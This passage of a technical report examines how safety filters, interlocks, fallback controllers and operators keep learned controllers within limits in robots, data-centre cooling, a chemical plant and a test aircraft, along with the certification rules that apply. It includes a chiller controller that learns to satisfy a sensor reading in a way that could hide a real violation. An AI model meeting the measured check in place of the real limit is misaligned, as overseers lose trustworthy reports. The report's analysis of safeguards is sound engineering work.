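The filter made a much larger difference during training. In separate simulations, policies with the filter broke a limit in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% without it. Some violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the solver exceed the limits, with a penalty, so that it always returned an answer.

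They used softened limits on the real drone too. The filter's guarantee also requires an upper bound on the difference between predicted and actual motion. The largest difference in their data was 0.1267, but they set the bound at 0.0515 because the large values were outliers. This made the filter less cautious, and the proof did not cover the worst errors they had measured.

In simulation, a policy can also come to depend on its filter. With a correction penalty of 1, the drone scored 214 out of 250 with the filter and only 31 without it. With a penalty of 10, it scored 211 with or without the filter. Every policy still broke the limits when the filter was removed, including those with the heaviest penalties.

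### What remains when the filter is gone?

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a safety filter only during training. The filter, based on a barrier function, corrects the policy's actions, and a penalty lowers the reward when the policy proposes an unsafe one. The trained policy then controls the robot without the filter. The team first tested this method on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

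| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both from 1.0% to 7.3%. When the filter was removed from the policy trained with the filter alone, that policy did worse than one trained without a filter.

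Most of the lasting benefit seems to come from the penalty, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance. With random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, which is better evidence that training with the filter adds some benefit.

The safety guarantee in *CBF-RL* no longer applies once the filter is removed after training. The theorem bounds how far a simplified model of the robot can drift towards danger, provided that every action satisfies the barrier condition. The filter enforces that condition during training. Afterwards, the condition holds only if the policy has learned to satisfy it, and no one has proved that it always will. Even during training, the theorem covers a moving point and not the whole body of a humanoid.

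Yang and colleagues accept this because a humanoid's estimates of its own position and speed are noisy, which makes a filter that relies on them less reliable, and because its onboard computer has little spare computing time. They argue that a policy can learn to choose safe actions directly from noisy observations.

The computing-time argument is weak for their own filter, which needs only one formula, but stronger for a filter like Shield-Loco's. The noise argument is better but incomplete, because the policy still relies on a camera to locate obstacles. If the camera misses one, the robot can walk into it with or without a filter.

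Yang and colleagues' strongest example is stair climbing. In the simulator, the filter uses the position of the next step to keep the foot from hitting its edge. The real robot, a Unitree G1, has no sensor for the stairs and climbs by feel, so the same filter would lack the position it needs. After training with the filter, the G1 climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without it made the robot catch its feet and stumble. The G1 also avoided obstacles when following its commands would have led to a collision. These runs show that the behaviour can transfer to a real robot, but the paper does not report how often it failed.

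### Which failures would appear in the filter's log?

In each failure in the table, one of the six assumptions behind the filter's guarantee did not hold. Whether an engineer would notice depends on what the log contains.

| Failure | Assumption it broke | Would the filter's log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated Go2 hit more obstacles when planning took 639 ms | Commands take effect on time | Yes, if it includes computing times |
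| The simulated Go2's legs hit obstacles between safe footholds | A safe action always exists, among those the filter can choose | Only the contacts that the filter predicted |
| The G1's arm came 1 mm too close to a switch | Commands take effect on time | Yes, if it includes measured positions as well as commands |
| The H1's joints exceeded their speed limits | The model is correct | Yes, if it includes measured speeds |
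| The H1's filter had no solution on simulated uneven ground | A safe action always exists | Yes, if it includes the solver's status |
| The simulated H1 fell without breaking a limit | The constraint captures the harm | No |
| A simulated G1 collided because its distances were wrong | The state is known | No, because it would contain the same wrong distances |
| The Crazyflie's prediction errors reached 2.5 times the bound | Disturbances stay within a known bound | Yes, if it includes predicted and measured motion |

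The first failure is the easiest to misread, because an engineer who tracked only predicted violations would have seen them fall from 9.1 to 6.5 and kept the slower setting. To detect the failures marked "no", the engineer needs a measurement that does not pass through the filter, such as a tilt sensor for falls or a bumper switch for collisions.

A robot that runs without a filter, like the one in *CBF-RL*, produces no record of interventions. An engineer could run the filter in the background, without letting it change commands, and count how often it would have intervened. Noisy position estimates would cause some false alarms, but a sudden rise in the count could give a warning before the first collision.

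## What keeps learned controllers within limits in working plants and vehicles?

Engineers have put learned controllers in charge of data-centre cooling, a chemical distillation column and a fighter jet. In most published cases, besides training the controller to stay within limits, they restricted its commands, left the existing safety systems running, kept a conventional controller ready and let people switch the learned one off.

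### Google's data centres

Cooling suits early trials of learned control because temperatures in a large building usually change over minutes, leaving time to react. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. They reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, although *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that the claim was neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible.

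Two years later, the software began to control the cooling directly, as Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the energy use of many possible actions. The software discarded any action whose predicted effects were uncertain or that broke the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to the ordinary rules.

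Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the potential energy savings. Savings still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gasparik and colleagues do not report how often the local system rejected an action or an operator took over, so readers cannot tell how much the system relied on these safeguards.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system in Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its algorithm as similar to Google's. The team came from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, so this description is fairly good evidence that Google used reinforcement learning.

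### Two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues give a much fuller account of what can go wrong. They controlled the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose its settings as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on commands, such as a chilled-water target between 40 and 52°F.
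2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the 24 sensor readings that had limits, looking 15 minutes ahead.
3. The controller discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a sensor limit. With a limit of 45°F, it would reject a prediction of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.6.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but uncertain one to learn more.
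5. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change the command before passing it to the equipment.

The 59 limits on commands always held, because the software never proposed a command outside them. The 24 limits on sensor readings held only if the predictions were right. Luo and colleagues considered a penalty for breaking these limits but found it very hard to get people to give specific penalty values.

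If a reading exceeded its limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no permitted action was left, control automatically returned to the plant's rule-based controller. Either company could also switch the learned controller off. It could resume only after a Trane operator flipped a switch by hand.

Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. Sensor readings got stuck, jumped or were in different units from the limits. The predictions of early versions of the networks did not depend on the proposed settings, because the old controller had hardly varied those settings and the training data therefore showed little of their effect. The networks' average prediction error did not reveal this fault. The team found it only by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect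 with what engineers expected.

The controller also learned to compensate for a difference between two temperature sensors. The sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the water had a limit of 45°F. The controller therefore set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was over its limit but was logged as within it.

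In three-month trials, the learned controller and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. This is a good result for a building where a small violation makes rooms slightly warm, but it would not be good enough where a single violation could injure someone.

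### Newer cooling systems

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on recorded data from a commercial data centre in China. In 2024, the policy controlled cooling in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours in total. The operator first allowed it to control four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six, then all of them. Cooling efficiency improved by 14% to 21%, and the team observed no temperature violations.

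The policy learned to respect the temperature threshold through a fixed penalty in its reward, which for each sensor in the cold aisles is proportional to

ln(1 + exp(temperature − threshold))

With a threshold of 25°C, this expression is 0.01 at 20°C, 0.31 at 24°C and 1.31 at 26°C, so the penalty starts to grow before the temperature reaches the limit. The penalty affects only what the policy learns. In operation, the software wrote commands directly to the cooling units. It also averaged each command with the previous four, which avoids sudden changes but slows the response. At one command every five minutes, a decision to run the fans faster takes 20 minutes to have its full effect.

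The early restriction to four units was itself a safeguard, because conventional controllers still ran the others. Zhan and colleagues compared rival algorithms on a test installation with 22 servers, not in the data centre, where the operator tolerated no violations. Two of the rivals used less energy in the test but let the air get too warm.

Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021, in which a policy trained in a simulator sets the airflow. Fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta reports that temperatures always stayed within specification. Meta had begun to extend the method to its other data centres, but does not explain what takes over if the policy fails.

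Some proposals add more checks before a policy reaches live equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests each action in a detailed simulation of the data centre, corrects it if it breaks a limit, and can ask an expert to approve it. The paper reports energy savings of up to 4.09% with no violations, but both results come from that same simulation. It also cites a survey in which the share of data-centre respondents who trusted AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

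*LC-Opt* (2025) describes a deployment plan that includes "shadow mode", in which a policy receives live sensor data and computes commands, but the software only logs them. Engineers can compare the policy's commands with the existing controller's at no risk to the plant. Shadow mode cannot show how the plant would have responded to the policy's commands, so the plan moves to live control in phases.

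### A distillation column

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the companies first trained the controller in a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted, before the controller began moving the valves itself.

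Fixed rules limit the controller's commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active. An interlock is a separate automatic rule that blocks or stops equipment under a set condition, for example by closing a steam valve when the pressure is too high. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Operators can also stop the AI and return to conventional control.

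In early 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. ENEOS formally adopted it the following year (Yokogawa, 2023). According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model and uses about 40% less steam than manual control did.

The published accounts mention few difficulties, and both companies have a commercial interest in the project. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, however, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller therefore ran without a takeover partly because people decided to let it continue. The calls also show a weakness in human supervision, since asking for permission delays the stop.

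### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that a learned agent can fly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its flights for the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A later team trained a different kind of neural network and flew it within six months. The paper notes that VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents, so these flights provide little evidence of how a learned agent would cope with either.

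In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on this aircraft. A human pilot was flying and deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin during the turn. While h is zero or more, it sends the aircraft

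(1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), with λ = exp(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is one and the aircraft makes the turn. The setting β determines how early the filter starts to intervene.

It has to intervene early because a fast aircraft needs a lot of room to turn. At 200 metres per second and a bank angle of 60 degrees, a half-turn takes 37 seconds and brings the aircraft up to 2.4 km closer to a boundary straight ahead.

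One of the tests limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. In the filter's simplified model of the aircraft, the load never overshoots the command, so the filter only had to keep the command within that range. On the real aircraft, the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to the delay between command and response. They still count all 14 test points as successes. An overshoot that small may be harmless, but a log of the filter's commands would show no violation. Even 14 clean results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

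The same kind of filter could supervise a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter in a simulation of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The network only had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, which is much easier than air combat.

### How quickly can each layer act?

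A library's budget works far too slowly to protect plants like these. On a cooling system that acts every five minutes, OmniSafe's default batch of 20,000 steps would take 69 days to collect. An episode of 1,000 steps would last three and a half days, and a budget of 25 would allow an average of about two hours above the temperature limit per episode. An engineer would therefore train the controller in a simulator or on recorded data, and the budget would have no direct effect on the live plant.

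| Layer | When it acts | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in training | After a batch of episodes | Costly behaviour in later policies | Harm during the batch, and anything after training |
| Limit on commands | Before each command | A setting outside the permitted range | A permitted setting that causes harm later |
| Check on predicted readings | Before each command | A setting that the model expects to break a limit | Whatever the model gets wrong |
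| Interlock | When a sensor reading crosses a threshold | Continued operation in a dangerous state | Harm that no sensor detects |
| Fallback controller | When a check or a person triggers it | Further decisions by the learned controller | The effects of earlier decisions |
| Operator | After noticing a problem and deciding to act | Problems for which nobody wrote a rule | Failures faster than a person can react |

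Suppose a fan fails and the air in front of the servers warms by 1°C per minute, starting from 23°C. A policy that has just made a decision will not make another for five minutes, by which time the air will have reached 28°C. An interlock that checks the temperature every second and has a threshold of 26°C acts after three minutes, regardless of what the policy has learned.

A fallback controller also needs time to reverse the effects of the controller it replaces. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours of data after each change of controller from their analysis, so that the effects of one would not be attributed to the other.

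None of these run-time layers requires a constrained reinforcement learning library. Luo et al. and Zhan et al. developed their own algorithms, and the DCVerse team used Tianshou, a general-purpose library. Companies may use OmniSafe or similar packages in working plants without publishing that they do.

### What certification asks for

Safety engineers distinguish the controller that runs a machine from the protective functions that prevent specific harms. A protective function is a complete chain of sensor, logic and actuator, such as one that cuts power to a compressor when its pressure is too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for these functions.

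Under this standard, the engineer must specify how often the function may fail, using one of four levels. At level 2, a function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. Software does not wear out as hardware does, so the standard addresses design errors by requiring a controlled development process. An assessor who is independent of the developers must be able to trace each safety requirement through the design and code to a test.

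A good operating record cannot replace this evidence. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n per hour. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours are therefore compatible with a failure every 28 days, and the four years at the ENEOS plant with one every 16 months. To show a rate below one failure per million hours by this method, a plant would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

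Research libraries do not meet these requirements as they stand. A budget limits an average cost, which does not give a failure rate. OmniSafe's automated tests cover most of its code, but that does not show that each safety requirement has a test. A trained network is even harder to assess, because no part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "stop above 26°C", and retraining can change every weight.

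Van der Zwaan (2026), chief product officer of Solid Sands, says manufacturers need to qualify both safety software and the tools used to produce it. Solid Sands sells products for qualifying tools, but IEC 61508 also sets requirements for development tools. For a learned component, those tools would include the training library and the machine-learning framework it runs on.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, in 2024. It offers guidance and does not set requirements for certification.

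### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for machines. It applies to machines entering the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Some older documents give 14 January, the date before an official correction, as a table by IBF Solutions shows.

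According to a summary by the European Parliament, the regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another covers machines with such systems built in.

Under this wording, what the learned component does matters as much as how it learns. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so its behaviour evolved. But if separate equipment provides the protection, such a controller does not ensure a safety function and would seem to fall outside both categories. A learned filter does ensure a safety function if it is the only thing keeping a robot arm away from a person.

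It is less clear whether a filter counts as "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training, as they do in most machine-learning products. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation does not define the term and suggests that the term covers more than many engineers assume. Intertek would gain business from a broad reading, but a manufacturer who assumes a narrow one risks selling a machine without a compulsory assessment.

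### Can a learned component provide the protection?

Under Sakura's principle, the learned component is only the controller under protection. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain the economic case for this arrangement in aviation. Formally verifying a complex autopilot can be prohibitively expensive, so engineers can instead use run time assurance, in which a monitor hands over to a verified recovery controller. They can then change the autopilot without verifying the recovery controller again.

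The same paper also supports the opposite view, because Lazarus and colleagues use reinforcement learning to design the monitor itself. It is hard to decide when a monitor should take over from the controller of an aircraft with complicated dynamics, and a monitor that intervenes too readily keeps the aircraft from doing its job. Some dangers are also hard to describe with a simple rule. A thermostat can detect an overheating server, but recognising a person in a camera image usually requires machine learning. The Machinery Regulation allows learned components of this kind if they pass an outside assessment.

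Cooling systems and distillation columns have little need for a learned protective function, since a temperature or pressure switch can protect them and is far easier to certify. Where no such switch exists, an engineer can limit the damage from a learned monitor's mistakes by allowing it only to trigger the backup earlier than a certified rule would. The certified rule still applies if the monitor misses a danger, but a false alarm triggers the backup unnecessarily. An unnecessary stop is acceptable in a factory, but an unnecessary takeover can be dangerous in an aircraft close to the ground.
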